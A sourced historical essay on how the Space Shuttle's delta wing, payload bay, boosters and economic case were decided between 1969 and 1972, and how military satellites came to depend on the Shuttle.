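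The orbiter lost much of the delta wing's cross-range advantage by flying so much of its entry at a high angle of attack. *From Runway to Orbit* (Iliff and Peebles 2004), Kenneth Iliff's memoir of his career as a NASA flight researcher, puts the Shuttle's highest hypersonic lift-to-drag ratio at a little over 1.8. But the orbiter stayed at a high angle for so long that it had no more cross-range than a vehicle whose best ratio was 1.0 or 1.1. NASA still had to build an orbiter that could fly the low-angle entry, whether or not a given mission used it.

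### Faget's straight-wing orbiter

Max Faget had designed the Mercury capsule, which carried the first American astronauts into orbit. Its blunt shape drew on work by H. Julian Allen and Alfred Eggers, researchers at NASA's predecessor agency, who had shown that a blunt object survives re-entry better than a sharp one. A blunt object pushes a strong shock wave ahead of itself, so most of the energy heats the air instead of the vehicle. Faget wanted an orbiter that would re-enter the same way and then land like an airplane.

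Faget's orbiter would come in with its nose very high and its flat underside facing forward. It would hold that position down to about 40,000 feet, slowing to less than 300 feet per second, or about 200 miles per hour. The pilot would then dive about 15,000 feet to gain enough speed for level flight, and land at about 130 knots. Faget dismissed wingless orbiters, which generated lift from the shape of their bodies, partly because they might have to land at nearly twice that speed.

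Because his orbiter would fly like an airplane only in the last few minutes, Faget could choose its wings purely for slow flight. The best wing for that was straight, like those on Second World War fighters. It was also narrow, which kept its weight low and left little surface to protect from heat.

The design's drawback was its limited cross-range of 230 nautical miles. Heppenheimer judges that straightforward changes would have raised this to the minimum that NASA wanted in 1969. No modest change would have raised it to 1,100. According to NASA's history of the first flight, Faget acknowledged that exceeding 230 would require more heat protection and therefore more weight.

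### Draper's case for the delta

Early in 1969 Alfred Draper, of the Air Force Flight Dynamics Laboratory in Ohio, began to criticize Faget's plan. His first objection was that the orbiter would descend with its nose so high that its wings would be fully stalled, producing too little lift to hold it up. The pilot would then have to dive to recover. The Air Force regarded stalls and dives as the usual way that crashes began. Draper wanted the orbiter to start gliding while it was still moving faster than sound, so that the pilot would have control much earlier.

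The shuttle had to stay balanced as it slowed from supersonic to subsonic speed in its glide. Engineers treat a wing's lift as if it acted at a single point, the center of lift. At supersonic speeds this point lies about halfway between the wing's front and back edges. It moves forward as the aircraft slows below the speed of sound, and the nose tends to pitch up unless something compensates. The Air Force had already dealt with this problem by using delta wings on its B-58 and XB-70 bombers and its SR-71 spy plane. A delta wing runs along much of the fuselage, and small movements of its elevons, the flaps at its back edge, are enough to restore the balance.

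Faget replied that his orbiter would never meet the problem. "The straight wing never flew at those speeds; it fell at those speeds," he told Heppenheimer. He also thought a delta would be difficult to land. Just before touchdown, a pilot raises the nose to gain lift and soften the landing. In a delta, the pilot does this by raising the elevons, which adds drag at once, while the extra lift comes only after the nose has risen. A delta that could land as slowly as his straight-wing orbiter would need a similar span and therefore a much larger wing area, which would make it heavier and leave more surface to protect from heat.

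Draper answered that an orbiter with straight wings would tend to become a delta as its designers solved its problems. They would have to add canards, small wings near the nose, to control the shifting center of lift. Because the canards would add lift at the front, the designers would have to move the main wings back to keep the vehicle balanced. Those wings would already be far back, because the heavy engines in the tail put an empty orbiter's center of gravity near the rear. The gap between wing and tail would almost close, and filling it would produce a delta. A delta also had room for the landing gear at its thick root. Near the speed of sound, it had less drag than a straight wing, and its center of lift shifted more slowly, giving the pilot more time to react.

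The orbiter that NASA built supports parts of both arguments. According to Young and colleagues, it began lowering its nose between Mach 14 and Mach 12. By Mach 2 it was flying at angles of attack of 3 to 10 degrees, much like an ordinary aircraft, so it had the long controlled glide that Draper wanted. But the delta wing also had the drawback that Faget had identified. It contributed more than any other part to the orbiter's weight, and NASA accepted a faster landing, at about 195 knots, to keep it small.

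| | Faget's straight-wing orbiter | Delta-wing orbiter |
|---|---|---|
| Hypersonic lift-to-drag ratio | 0.5 | 1.7 |
| Cross-range | 230 nautical miles | 1,100 nautical miles required |
| Start of controlled gliding | After a dive from about 40,000 feet | At hypersonic speed |
| Landing speed | About 130 knots | About 195 knots as built |

### Heat, area and weight

Every returning orbiter has to lose the same speed, but the way it slows down determines how much heat reaches its skin. An orbiter that enters with its underside facing forward slows quickly, and the shock wave carries off most of the energy. An orbiter gliding at a lower angle produces less drag, takes longer to slow down, and loses more of its energy to friction with the air along its surface. Faget described such a vehicle as "stuck in the atmosphere, going fast for a long time."

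Designers must allow for both the rate of heating and the total heat. The rate determines how hot the surface gets, and so which materials can survive there, while the total determines how much heat soaks inward, and so how thick the insulation must be. Aluminum, the metal NASA eventually used for the orbiter's main structure, can withstand about 300 degrees Fahrenheit, and titanium about 650. The silica tiles that Lockheed and NASA were developing could survive 2,500 degrees at their outer surface, but on a longer glide they had to be thicker to keep the metal underneath below its limit.

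Heppenheimer concludes that the Air Force's requirements increased the need for heat protection in two ways. The delta wing had a larger surface to cover, even if the orbiter never used its cross-range. Gliding for 1,100 nautical miles also raised both the rate and the duration of the heating on that surface. This made the vehicle heavier and more expensive.

Young and colleagues show how the cross-range requirement conflicted with the rest of the design. They call NASA's choice of reusable insulation, rather than a structure that could withstand the heat itself, the most significant decision of the 1970–71 studies for the orbiter's aerodynamics. To limit heating, the insulation needed as high an angle of attack as possible during entry, between 30 and 50 degrees. The Air Force's requirement pushed the angle to 30 degrees or lower. Other missions entered at 40 degrees, which lengthened the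 insulation's life.

Draper and his colleagues disputed that delta wings ran hotter, claiming that they heated up less than straight wings. NASA's history of the first flight repeats the claim but notes that the subject is complex. The two sides may have been comparing different things. Sweeping back the front edge of a wing reduces the heating along that edge, and a larger wing lets an orbiter slow down in thinner air. If a straight-wing and a delta-wing orbiter both came in at a high angle, the delta could heat up less at some points on its surface. Heppenheimer compares a straight-wing orbiter on a short, steep entry with a delta on a long glide. That comparison is relevant to the Air Force's requirement, though it may not be a fair one between the two wings.

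### The paired studies of 1970 and 1971

In 1970 NASA ordered paired designs for orbiters with 200 and 1,500 nautical miles of cross-range, which should have shown how much weight and expense the longer glide added. They confirmed Faget's warning in general terms, since the 1,500-mile orbiters needed delta wings and more heat protection. Heppenheimer explains why greater cross-range made an orbiter heavier and more expensive, but he gives no figure for the difference.

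Any single figure would be hard to trust in any case. An orbiter's weight depended heavily on the size of its wing, which depended on how fast it was allowed to land. At first NASA set no common landing speed, so, as Young and colleagues explain, nobody could easily compare the weights of different companies' designs. Midway through the studies, NASA told all the companies to assume 165 knots. That was faster than Faget's 130 knots, so it removed some of the wing-size advantage he had claimed for the straight wing.

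The choice of metal also affected the comparison. According to Heppenheimer's account for NASA, a titanium orbiter would weigh about 15 percent less than an aluminum one, including insulation, because it needed less insulation. But titanium structures could cost up to three times as much. Engineers at Grumman, which was also studying the Shuttle, complained that it was frustrating and inaccurate to compare weights and costs from firms that had each used their own assumptions. They designed two versions of their own orbiter under the same rules to compare internal and external fuel tanks.

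NASA apparently did not wait for the comparison to finish. It accepted the 1,100-mile requirement in January 1971, while the companies were still working on both versions in 11-month studies that could not have ended before April. It may already have seen enough interim results to choose a delta wing on engineering grounds.

Faget's team in Houston kept looking for a way around the decision. In May 1971 it drew two orbiters, the MSC-020 and MSC-021, with straight wings and a payload of 20,000 pounds. Later that month it produced the MSC-023, which had delta wings and the full-sized cargo hold. Heppenheimer calls this the first outline of the orbiter that NASA would build. Some of the team's later designs went back to straight or swept wings. Dale Myers, the head of human spaceflight at NASA, ended the work. "I just denied MSC [the Houston center] further activities on the straight-wing version,"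 he recalled.

### Would NASA have chosen the delta anyway?

Two men who had worked on the Shuttle's design disagreed publicly about whether the military's demand for cross-range had led NASA to switch from a straight wing to a delta. John Logsdon, a historian on the Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003), raised the question at a hearing on April 23, 2003, while the board was examining the loss of the Shuttle Columbia that February. Milton Silveira, who had helped run the Shuttle's design in Houston, said that a few NASA engineers had received clearance to learn about the Air Force's programs, and that once they understood its requirements, they changed the design to meet them.

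Robert Thompson, who managed the Shuttle program from 1970 to 1981, called it "absolutely a myth" that the Air Force had made NASA do something it did not want to do. He said NASA had wanted cross-range for emergencies during launch, and had wanted pilots to fly the orbiter from the beginning of re-entry instead of holding it in a stall and tipping it over near the runway. The capability "just happened" to suit the Air Force, he said. He also said that straight wings would have needed the same heat protection.

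Thompson's criticism of the straight wing has independent support. In NASA (2013), George Ware, who tested orbiter models in wind tunnels at NASA's Langley center, said that as a straight-wing orbiter began to fly, the airflow would take hold on one wing before the other, making the vehicle flip over and crash. He said the tests confirmed what his group already suspected. This is close to the failure that Draper feared, and it would have been just as dangerous on a civilian flight to a space station. If the results were as clear as Ware remembered, NASA would have had to abandon Faget's wings or find a remedy, whatever the Air Force wanted.

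Other concerns also strongly influenced the wing's final shape. In late 1972 NASA told Rockwell to adopt a double-delta wing, in which a narrow, sharply swept section runs forward from the main triangle along the fuselage. According to Young and colleagues, a year of NASA studies had shown that this design landed exceptionally well. If tests later revealed a problem with balance, engineers could reshape the forward section without redesigning the main wing. The designers chose the sweep of the main wing's front edge so that the wing could be as small as possible while still giving the required landing speed, and so that its insulation could last 100 flights.

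Thompson's claim about cross-range itself is weaker, because NASA's written requirements still allowed a low figure in December 1970. An emergency after a launch from Florida did not require 1,100 either, because the orbiter could land elsewhere in the United States. Thompson may have been describing what he and his colleagues in Houston came to believe during detailed design, but the agency's documents show that it had been prepared to build an orbiter with much less cross-range. His statement about heat protection also conflicts with NASA's own comparison of the two wings and with the explanation of entry angles by Young and colleagues. Thompson had led the Shuttle's development, and he insisted that "NASA built exactly the vehicle it wanted to build" when he testified less than three months after Columbia was destroyed.

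Silveira also had a history with the design, having worked closely with Faget and criticized wingless orbiters for the same reasons. His recollection nevertheless agrees with the documents from 1969 and 1970 and with that of a third NASA engineer, Iliff, who started working on the Shuttle in 1971 at NASA's flight research center in California. Iliff recalled that the military had advocates in Congress and elsewhere who insisted that the design meet its cross-range and payload needs.

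At the end of 1969, three of the four firms studying the Shuttle proposed straight wings, including General Dynamics, whose design folded its wings into the body to protect them from the heat of re-entry. Lockheed instead proposed a wingless orbiter with a broad triangular underside. Heppenheimer says this shape looked like a good way to meet the Air Force's need for cross-range. However, the firms knew that Faget's straight-wing design was popular at NASA, so their proposals may reflect what they expected NASA to buy more than what they thought would fly best.

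An official NASA account written before the first launch, reproduced in American Spacecraft's *What Shaped the Design*, attributes the delta wing to systems analysts who weighed maneuverability for an emergency landing against greater heating. It does not mention any Air Force role in the decision. That omission is only weak evidence that the Air Force had no influence, because the two agencies had agreed in 1970 that military reasons for particular requirements could remain secret.

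Judging by the technical evidence, NASA would probably have given up Faget's straight wing without military pressure, though perhaps later and after more argument. The Air Force would have had some influence even then, because Draper, the delta's most prominent advocate, worked in one of its laboratories. But choosing a delta for control and landing would not have committed NASA to 1,100 nautical miles of cross-range. NASA could have designed the orbiter to enter at a 40-degree angle of attack on every flight and matched its heat protection to that angle. The need to enter at 30 degrees or less is the part of the design that the engineers attributed directly to the Air Force.

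## The payload bay and the budget decision, 1970–1972

The Shuttle's payload bay was 60 feet long mainly to fit spy satellites and 15 feet wide mainly to suit NASA's plans for a space station, although NASA also had some use for the length and the Air Force for the width. In 1971 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) tried to make the Shuttle smaller. NASA defended the full size, even though the second-ranking official in the Pentagon had privately told NASA's administrator that the military requirements could change.

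### Origins of the 15-by-60-foot bay

Early Shuttle studies considered a bay 22 feet wide and 30 feet long as well as the longer, narrower one that Paine proposed in January 1970. The narrower bay's 15-foot width suited a new plan for space stations. Designers had long assumed that a Saturn rocket would launch a station in one piece, and in mid-1970 the companies working on it were still designing a four-deck cylinder 33 feet across. As the prospect of more Saturns faded, NASA turned to stations that astronauts would assemble from smaller cylinders, each launched on a separate Shuttle flight. A 15-foot bay could carry cylinders 14 feet across.

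The Air Force explained its needs in a classified briefing to the joint committee on June 29, 1970. According to Heppenheimer's history for NASA, its officers gave the size and weight of current satellites, forecast those of the next eight to ten years, and reviewed the cargo capacity of past Air Force rockets. Reconnaissance satellites were telescopes and had to be long to take the sharpest pictures. Corona satellites, with their upper stages, had already grown from 19 to 26 feet in length.

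The Air Force also wanted a 15-foot width, partly because the Titan III-D rocket limited satellites to a diameter of ten feet, which complicated their design. A wider bay would also hold the space tug, a reusable rocket stage that NASA hoped to develop to move satellites between the Shuttle's low orbit and higher ones. These reasons help explain why Major Crotty rejected Faget's suggestion of a 12-foot bay so firmly. Faget saw no civilian need for 15 feet, but NASA later told the OMB that crewed payloads and some scientific and planetary spacecraft needed more than 13.

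The requirement to lift 40,000 pounds into a low polar orbit also allowed for growth. The largest new spy satellite weighed close to 30,000 pounds, and the Air Force expected its successors to be heavier.

In June 1971 Dale Myers asked Grant Hansen whether a bay of 12 by 40 feet would be enough. Hansen replied on June 21 that length mattered more than width. He had two forecasts of military payloads for 1981 to 1990. With a 40-foot bay, 71 of the 149 payloads in one forecast (48 percent) and 129 of the 232 in the other (56 percent) would still need rockets of the Titan III class. If the Defense Department had to keep some expendable rockets for these satellites, he wrote, the Shuttle would lose much of its economic appeal to the department.

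Hansen's counts are the most specific surviving evidence for the 60-foot length. However, they came from the Air Force, which was demanding that length, and they were forecasts of satellites up to 19 years away, many of them not yet designed. He gave no similar count for a bay of the same length but three feet narrower.

### Whether HEXAGON set the length

HEXAGON, known to outsiders as Big Bird, was an NRO satellite that photographed large areas and returned its film to Earth in capsules. It first flew in June 1971, on a Titan III-D. Heppenheimer, whose history for NASA relies on Jeffrey Richelson's book about spy satellites, gives its length as 40 feet. By that figure, HEXAGON would have fitted easily into a much shorter bay. He therefore cites the next reconnaissance satellite, KENNEN, which sent its pictures by radio and which he says was 64 feet long.

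This explanation has two problems. According to Heppenheimer, the size of KENNEN had not been settled in 1970, when the Air Force asked for a 60-foot bay, and a satellite 64 feet long would not have fit in it.

Both Richelson and Heppenheimer were writing while HEXAGON was still secret. The NRO declassified it in 2011 and gave its length as about 60 feet, which matches the requirement. Other evidence also supports a link between the satellite and the requirement. HEXAGON was at an advanced stage of development in 1970. In his June 1971 letter, Hansen said the requirement reflected payloads "presently in the inventory," a possible reusable upper stage, and some allowance for growth. McLucas recalled that he and Foster sized the bay for their largest satellites.

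James Fletcher, who became NASA's administrator in May 1971, wrote in a memorandum that he could not discuss the program there, but that David Packard, the deputy secretary of defense, "knew quite well which program caused the length difficulty." This suggests a single secret program. HEXAGON is the best fit, but this is an inference because neither Hansen nor Fletcher named it. HEXAGON probably set the minimum length, and the Air Force had further reasons to insist on it because it also wanted to carry upper stages and larger future satellites.

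### The economic case

NASA had to persuade the budget office that the Shuttle would save money. When the office compared the development cost with the later savings, it discounted future money, because a dollar now is worth more than a dollar in ten years, even without inflation. At a yearly discount rate r, a sum S received after t years has a present value of S/(1 + r)^t. The office applied a 10 percent rate to the Shuttle, so a saving of $1,000 ten years away was worth only about $386. NASA would spend most of the development money in the 1970s and collect the savings in the 1980s, so this rate greatly weakened its case.

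In August 1969 the office compared the Shuttle with the Titan III, assuming 15, 20 or 25 NASA flights a year and 15, 20 or 30 military ones. Heppenheimer reproduces the results in his NASA history.

| Average flights per year | NASA activity | Military activity | Saving before discounting, 1970–1985 | Saving at a 10 percent rate | Rate at which the Shuttle breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | High | High | $6.0 billion | –$0.2 billion | 9 percent |
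| 45 | High | Medium | $5.0 billion | –$0.4 billion | 8 percent |
| 40 | Medium | Medium | $2.0 billion | –$0.9 billion | 5 percent |
| 36 | Medium | Low | $1.5 billion | –$1.1 billion | 4 percent |
| 28 | Low | Low | $0.5 billion | –$1.3 billion | 1.5 percent |

The Shuttle failed the 10 percent test in every case and came closest with the most flights. The low military launch rate was about the actual rate at the time, so the high rate assumed that military launches would double. But HEXAGON was about to replace many of the smaller Corona satellites and would need fewer launches. Reducing NASA's flights from high to medium lowered the break-even rate by three percentage points, while reducing military flights by one level lowered it by only one.

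NASA's own launch spending was too small to justify the Shuttle. Its budget request for fiscal year 1971 included only $125 million for expendable rockets, or 3.7 percent of the total. Robert Lindley, the engineering director who handled the economic studies at headquarters, argued that the Shuttle would also make satellites cheaper. Because the Shuttle could carry larger and heavier satellites, builders could use standard parts instead of designing light, compact ones for each satellite. Astronauts could check satellites in orbit, replace faulty parts, or bring them home for repair. Joseph McGolrick, another NASA manager, later recalled that Lindley had charmed colleagues into guessing at savings that none of them could know.

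On the budget office's advice, Lindley hired Mathematica, a Princeton consulting firm founded by the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who had helped create game theory. Morgenstern and Klaus Heiss directed the work. Mathematica took its forecast of satellite missions from NASA and the Aerospace Corporation, which had close ties to the Air Force. Lockheed estimated how much the Shuttle would reduce satellite costs. It was also studying Shuttle designs for NASA and so had an interest in the result.

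Heiss and Morgenstern's final report, *Economic Analysis of the Space Shuttle System* (January 31, 1972), considered two programs for 1979 to 1990. One included every military mission in the forecast and had 624 Shuttle flights, or 52 a year. The other left out some military missions that particularly suited the Shuttle and had 514 flights, or about 43 a year. At a 10 percent discount rate, Heiss and Morgenstern estimated that the Shuttle's benefits would justify spending up to $13.9 billion on it in the first case and $10.2 billion in the second. They expected the Shuttle, the tug, the launch sites and a fleet of five orbiters to cost about $7.5 billion, and estimated that the Shuttle would break even at 25 to 30 flights a year.

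NASA's forecast of about 50 flights a year depended on launching all the military's satellites, but Mathematica's favorable verdict did not. The study did not show what would happen if the Shuttle lost all its military work. Planners expected military and intelligence satellites to make up 34 percent of space traffic. If they accounted for the same share of the 624 flights, removing them would leave about 34 flights a year, only slightly above the break-even range. This rough calculation suggests that the Shuttle could lose its military work and still pay for itself only if nearly everything else went as planned.

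Heiss and Morgenstern compared the Shuttle with a new family of expendable rockets for the 514-flight program. Before discounting, the Shuttle would save about $4 billion on launches but cost about $5.5 billion more to develop and equip. It came out ahead only because they expected it to save another $6.5 billion or so on satellites. Those savings assumed that the Shuttle and the tug would retrieve used satellites and that repairing one would cost about 39 percent as much as building it, though NASA had no experience of retrieving or repairing satellites.

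Alexander Flax, who had directed the NRO before McLucas, chaired a White House panel that reviewed the project in 1971. In October he warned that NASA's estimate of development costs might be 30 to 50 percent too low. He made what he thought were generous assumptions, with 40 flights a year over 13 years and recovery of half the cost of the satellites. The savings still came to only about $11 billion, before discounting, while the one-time costs could reach $15 billion. A member of his staff recalled that nobody on the panel believed the mission forecast.

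### What happens when users leave

A launch system has fixed costs, such as wages for the people who maintain the vehicles and launch pads, that stay about the same however often it flies. Each flight adds other costs, such as propellant and a new fuel tank. If F is the yearly fixed cost, v the added cost of one flight and N the number of flights per year, the average cost of a flight is F/N + v.

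Suppose that F is $300 million and v is $4 million. These figures are invented, but they give a cost per flight close to what NASA was promising by 1972. With 50 flights a year, each costs 300/50 + 4, or $10 million. If the military withdraws 17 flights, each of the remaining 33 costs 300/33 + 4, or about $13.1 million. The total bill falls by $68 million, but the remaining users must pay the military's share of the fixed costs.

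NASA's forecasts put an average launch on an expendable rocket at about $12 million. In the example, the Shuttle would be cheaper than its rivals, but losing the military's flights would make it more expensive. Other users would then have a reason to leave too, raising the cost again. NASA needed military satellites to keep the average cost down, even if the Air Force paid the full added cost of each flight. The Shuttle never came close to 50 flights a year.

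### The budget ceiling of 1971

In May 1971 the OMB proposed to limit NASA's spending to $3.2 billion a year for the next five years. George Low concluded that the Shuttle could take no more than $1 billion of that in any one year. NASA was then planning two winged vehicles, each with its own crew. The booster, larger than a Boeing 747, would carry the orbiter to high altitude and then fly back to a runway. The Aerospace Corporation estimated that the pair would cost $9.9 billion to develop, including $2.3 billion in the most expensive year.

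The first large saving came from moving the orbiter's fuel outside it. Liquid hydrogen made up about a seventh of the propellant's weight but nearly three-quarters of its volume. Grumman found that putting the hydrogen in throwaway tanks reduced the empty weight of the two vehicles from 1.02 million pounds to 692,000, and Grumman's estimate of peak yearly spending fell from $2.2 billion to $1.85 billion. The tanks would cost $740,000 per flight, but Grumman expected savings elsewhere to cover that. Designers then also moved the liquid oxygen outside, in a single tank under the orbiter.

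Fletcher adopted external tanks in June 1971. The change also solved some technical problems, as Heppenheimer explains in his history for NASA. Hydrogen leaking inside an orbiter might collect and explode, but a leak from an external tank would disperse. If the Shuttle gained weight during development, engineers could lengthen the tank without redesigning the orbiter. A larger tank also let the orbiter provide more of the speed needed to reach orbit, so the booster could separate at a lower speed and needed less heat protection.

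By autumn NASA was considering two reusable boosters. One was the first stage of the Saturn V Moon rocket with wings and a crew added. The other was a simple, uncrewed liquid-fueled rocket that would use gas pressure instead of pumps to feed its engines and land in the sea by parachute. Heiss thought NASA should save more by firing the orbiter's engines at liftoff and attaching two smaller boosters to the sides of the tank. He calculated that even if this raised the cost per flight to $10 million, 95 percent of the planned missions would still be cheaper than on expendable rockets.

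NASA managers resisted the proposal by Heiss and Morgenstern. Heiss blamed their preference for advanced technology and for having a crew in both vehicles. He also recalled that some people at NASA wanted a booster project to give work to the Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, which had built the Saturn rockets. At the end of October he and Morgenstern sent the proposal directly to Fletcher, bypassing the managers who might have delayed it. Contractors soon reported that designs of this kind would cost $4 billion to $5 billion to develop, with peak spending below $1 billion a year. On November 22 Low told the OMB that a version with liquid-fueled boosters was the most promising.

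In six months NASA had halved the estimated development cost while keeping the payload bay and lifting capacity the same. The OMB's staff took this as a sign that NASA could cut the cost further. Donald Rice, the assistant director who oversaw NASA's budget, later complained that the agency would redesign the vehicle but hardly discuss what it needed to do. His criticism is fair, since most of the designs that NASA compared that autumn could carry the same large payload. NASA was reluctant to reconsider that payload partly because the military requirements supported its forecast of flights and its alliance with the Air Force.

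At the OMB's review of NASA's budget on October 22, the staff said they wanted to cancel the Shuttle. Caspar Weinberger, the deputy director, refused. In August he had written to Nixon to oppose deep cuts at NASA, warning that canceling the last two Apollo flights would strengthen a belief that America's best years were over. Nixon had noted in the margin, "I agree with Cap." At the review, Weinberger told Rice that the country would have some kind of shuttle but left him free to look for a cheaper one.

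### The smaller shuttle of December 1971

On December 2 the OMB sent Nixon a proposal for a shuttle costing $4 billion to $5 billion. Separate papers for NASA specified a payload of 30,000 pounds and a bay 10 feet wide and 30 feet long. The Titan III would continue to launch the few largest payloads, including big intelligence satellites. The OMB added that for national security "we may not want all our eggs in one basket." Nixon accepted the proposal about a week later. Fletcher and Low learned of it on December 11, and Fletcher told White House officials that he could not accept it.

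The OMB calculated that its shuttle could still carry about 80 percent of the payloads planned for the larger designs. Hansen estimated that a shorter bay would exclude a much larger share, but he counted only military payloads, so the two figures need not conflict. If about a third of all payloads were military and half of those needed the longer bay, a smaller shuttle would lose about a sixth of the total. The OMB was willing to launch those payloads on the Titan III. Losing them would weaken NASA's economic case for the Shuttle and its ties to the Pentagon.

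Fletcher knew that the Pentagon might accept less. Over lunch on October 19, Packard had told him he was uneasy about the Air Force's requirements. Packard thought the cross-range figure might be artificial and easy to change if it was causing trouble, though he admitted he did not fully understand its implications. They agreed that the weight requirement was somewhat arbitrary and that something could be done about the length. Fletcher recorded the conversation in a memorandum to Low but did not tell the OMB, since he was about to bargain with it over the Shuttle's size.

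Packard's remarks are strong evidence that by late 1971 the Pentagon's leadership was willing to negotiate the military's requirements. The Air Force and the NRO might still have refused to change them, since Hansen had insisted in writing on the full payload bay four months earlier. But NASA had an opportunity to ask for less demanding requirements and did not use it to drop the cross-range.

NASA reconsidered the cross-range requirement because a smaller orbiter might have gone back to Faget's straight wings. Charles Donlan, the acting director of the Shuttle program, ruled this out in a memorandum to Low. He called high cross-range "fundamental to the operation of the orbiter" because it gave crews more ways to escape an emergency and more chances to return to Cape Canaveral. Delta wings would also make the orbiter steadier and keep its sides at 600 to 800 degrees Fahrenheit, compared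 with 900 to 1,300 with straight wings. Donlan wrote this 11 months after NASA had accepted the Air Force's terms, so the memorandum is weak evidence of what NASA would have chosen at the start, but it shows that by then the program's own managers wanted to keep the capability.

On December 29 Fletcher offered Weinberger a compromise, with a bay 14 by 45 feet and a payload of 45,000 pounds. He called it the smallest useful vehicle, though he and Low had privately agreed they could accept a bay 14 by 40 feet and a payload of 40,000 pounds. His letter compared five options, according to the NASA history.

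| Option | Payload bay (feet) | Payload (pounds) | Development cost | Cost per flight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OMB proposal | 10 × 30 | 30,000 | $4.7 billion | $6.6 million |
| Earlier NASA design | 12 × 40 | 30,000 | $4.9 billion | $7.0 million |
| NASA's compromise | 14 × 45 | 45,000 | $5.0 billion | $7.5 million |
| Slightly reduced design | 14 × 50 | 65,000 | $5.2 billion | $7.6 million |
| Full size | 15 × 60 | 65,000 | $5.5 billion | $7.7 million |

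By these figures, the full-sized Shuttle would cost 17 percent more to develop than the OMB's but would carry more than twice the weight in four and a half times the space. The cost per pound at full load would fall from $220 to $118. NASA had produced these figures, which supported the choice it preferred, during a bitter argument. William Lilly, the agency's chief budget officer, later said that its studies at the time were meant to show that the OMB's staff were biased and wrong. The comparison also assumed that NASA could fill the larger bay, and a half-empty Shuttle would lose much of its advantage per pound.

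George Shultz, the director of the OMB, thought the full size made the most sense as soon as he saw the presentation. Rice objected, and Shultz let him send NASA another set of questions on New Year's Eve. NASA replied that a 12-by-40-foot shuttle would lose most military payloads, all crewed ones and most planetary ones. When the two sides met in Shultz's office on January 3, 1972, Rice still wanted a smaller design, and Edward David, Nixon's science adviser, wanted to postpone the decision for several months. Shultz chose the full-sized Shuttle.

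The only known account written soon afterward is Low's, which records the decision without explaining it. Three other NASA officials later repeated what they had heard. Lilly said that Shultz had telephoned Morgenstern during the meeting to ask about the economic study. According to Donlan, who had heard it from Fletcher, a 45-foot bay would save little money and rule out many Air Force missions, so Shultz asked why NASA did not build the bay it wanted. Willis Shapley, another senior official, recalled that Shultz had studied the analysis for hours and decided that if the government was going to build the Shuttle, it should build the big one. These accounts are secondhand but compatible. The small difference in estimated cost appears to have decided the matter, with the military missions as a further reason to build the larger bay.

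### Nixon's approval

Fletcher and Low met Nixon in San Clemente, California, on January 5, 1972. The meeting was scheduled for 15 minutes and ran for more than half an hour. According to Low's record, Nixon was interested in what the Shuttle might do, and there was little discussion of its dimensions. He told them to stress its civilian uses but not to hesitate to mention the military ones. He liked the idea that ordinary people could fly on it, that it might respond quickly to earthquakes and floods, and that it might carry nuclear waste into space. He agreed that it was a good investment because it promised to cut the cost of spaceflight to a tenth, but added that the country would have to build it even if it were a poor one.

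Jobs also mattered to the decision. Fletcher had told the White House in November that an early start would create 8,800 jobs by the end of 1972, an election year, and 24,000 by the end of 1973. John Ehrlichman, Nixon's chief domestic adviser, later said that employment in the states that could decide the election had been a very important consideration. The administration had spent the second half of 1971 looking for projects that could employ aerospace workers, such as high-speed railways, but had approved none. An official who worked on that search denied that the White House had treated the Shuttle as a substitute for it. Even so, because the search had produced no projects, Nixon still had money in the budget and an aerospace industry that needed work.

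Nixon's reasons suggest that he would probably have approved a smaller Shuttle, as he had a month earlier. Military backing may have helped get NASA to that point, but no surviving account suggests that he chose the full size because of particular Air Force requirements. One of the Flax panel's staff doubted that Nixon would have argued with NASA over whether the bay should be 45 or 60 feet long.

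### The choice of solid boosters

NASA now had its full-sized orbiter but had not chosen the boosters. Under Shultz's terms, development could cost no more than $5.5 billion. By March the estimate for the orbiter alone had risen from about $3.1 billion to $3.7 billion, which left much less for everything else.

| Type of booster | Total development cost | Cost per flight |
|---|---|---|
| Liquid fuel, fed by gas pressure | $6.21 billion | $9.3 million |
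| Liquid fuel, fed by pumps | $5.88 billion | $8.6 million |
| Solid fuel | $5.15 billion | $10.4 million |

Only solid boosters met the limit. The Air Force had developed large ones for the Titan III, so estimates for them were also more reliable. NASA expected to recover the steel casings from the sea, and a lost casing would cost much less to replace than a liquid-fueled booster. In March NASA chose two solid boosters, 156 inches in diameter, the largest size that could travel by rail. The Titan's 120-inch boosters, already in production, might have served a shuttle with a smaller payload, so the cost of the full-sized Shuttle included a new booster.

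McDonnell Douglas had reviewed 2,128 firings of solid rocket motors and found 13 relevant failures. It reported that crews could usually escape such a failure by ending the flight early, but that there might be no time to detect hot gas burning through a booster's casing next to the tank or the orbiter. Large boosters were built in segments, and the joints between them were especially vulnerable. The company recommended thicker insulation and two rubber seals, called O-rings, at each joint. The Shuttle's boosters did have two O-rings, but gas escaped past both of them in a joint on Challenger's right-hand booster in January 1986.

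The March estimates included $260 million for extra solid rockets that might have carried the orbiter away from a failing launch. John Sullivan, an OMB economist, wrote that the case for them "seems weak," and NASA soon dropped the rockets. The cost ceiling alone did not require this, since the estimate for solid boosters was below $5.5 billion even with the escape rockets included. The earlier design had not been safe in this respect either, because engineers had never worked out how the crew of its winged booster would escape. But solid boosters cannot be shut down once lit, and crews of the Shuttle that NASA built had no way to get clear of them until they burned out, about two minutes after liftoff.

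## How military satellites came to depend on the Shuttle, 1972–1981

By March 1972 NASA had sized the Shuttle for the military's largest satellites, but the Pentagon had promised to use it only if it worked well and saved money. That July, Leslie Dirks of the CIA listed what the intelligence agencies might do with it. The Shuttle could lift more than existing rockets, and its crew might check a satellite before releasing it, repair one in orbit, bring one home or assemble large structures. All these ideas required a reliable and economical Shuttle, according to *NASA's Secret Relationships*, a collection of declassified documents (David 2015). The Pentagon expected to fly about 20 missions a year from 1978 to 1990 and to give up expendable rockets once the Shuttle was proven.

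### Fly before buy

On March 20, 1975, James Plummer, the director of the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), signed a policy on moving its satellites to the Shuttle. He set no dates and left the details to the heads of the NRO's three satellite programs, run by the Air Force, the CIA and the Navy. The NRO would watch the Shuttle perform before committing fully, an approach called "fly-before-buy." The Space Review's *The NRO and the Space Shuttle* describes the policy from declassified papers and from *Sharing Space*, an official NRO history that Vance Mitchell wrote in 2012.

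According to an NRO paper of March 1981, reported in The Space Review's *Back in black*, the NRO would not begin the final design or manufacture of any satellite that needed the Shuttle until the Shuttle had shown in orbit that it could do the job. Because satellites take years to build, this meant a long delay. NASA had expected the Shuttle to enter service in 1978 or 1979, but the NRO's satellites would not start using it until 1984 or 1985, and even then many would not take full advantage of it.

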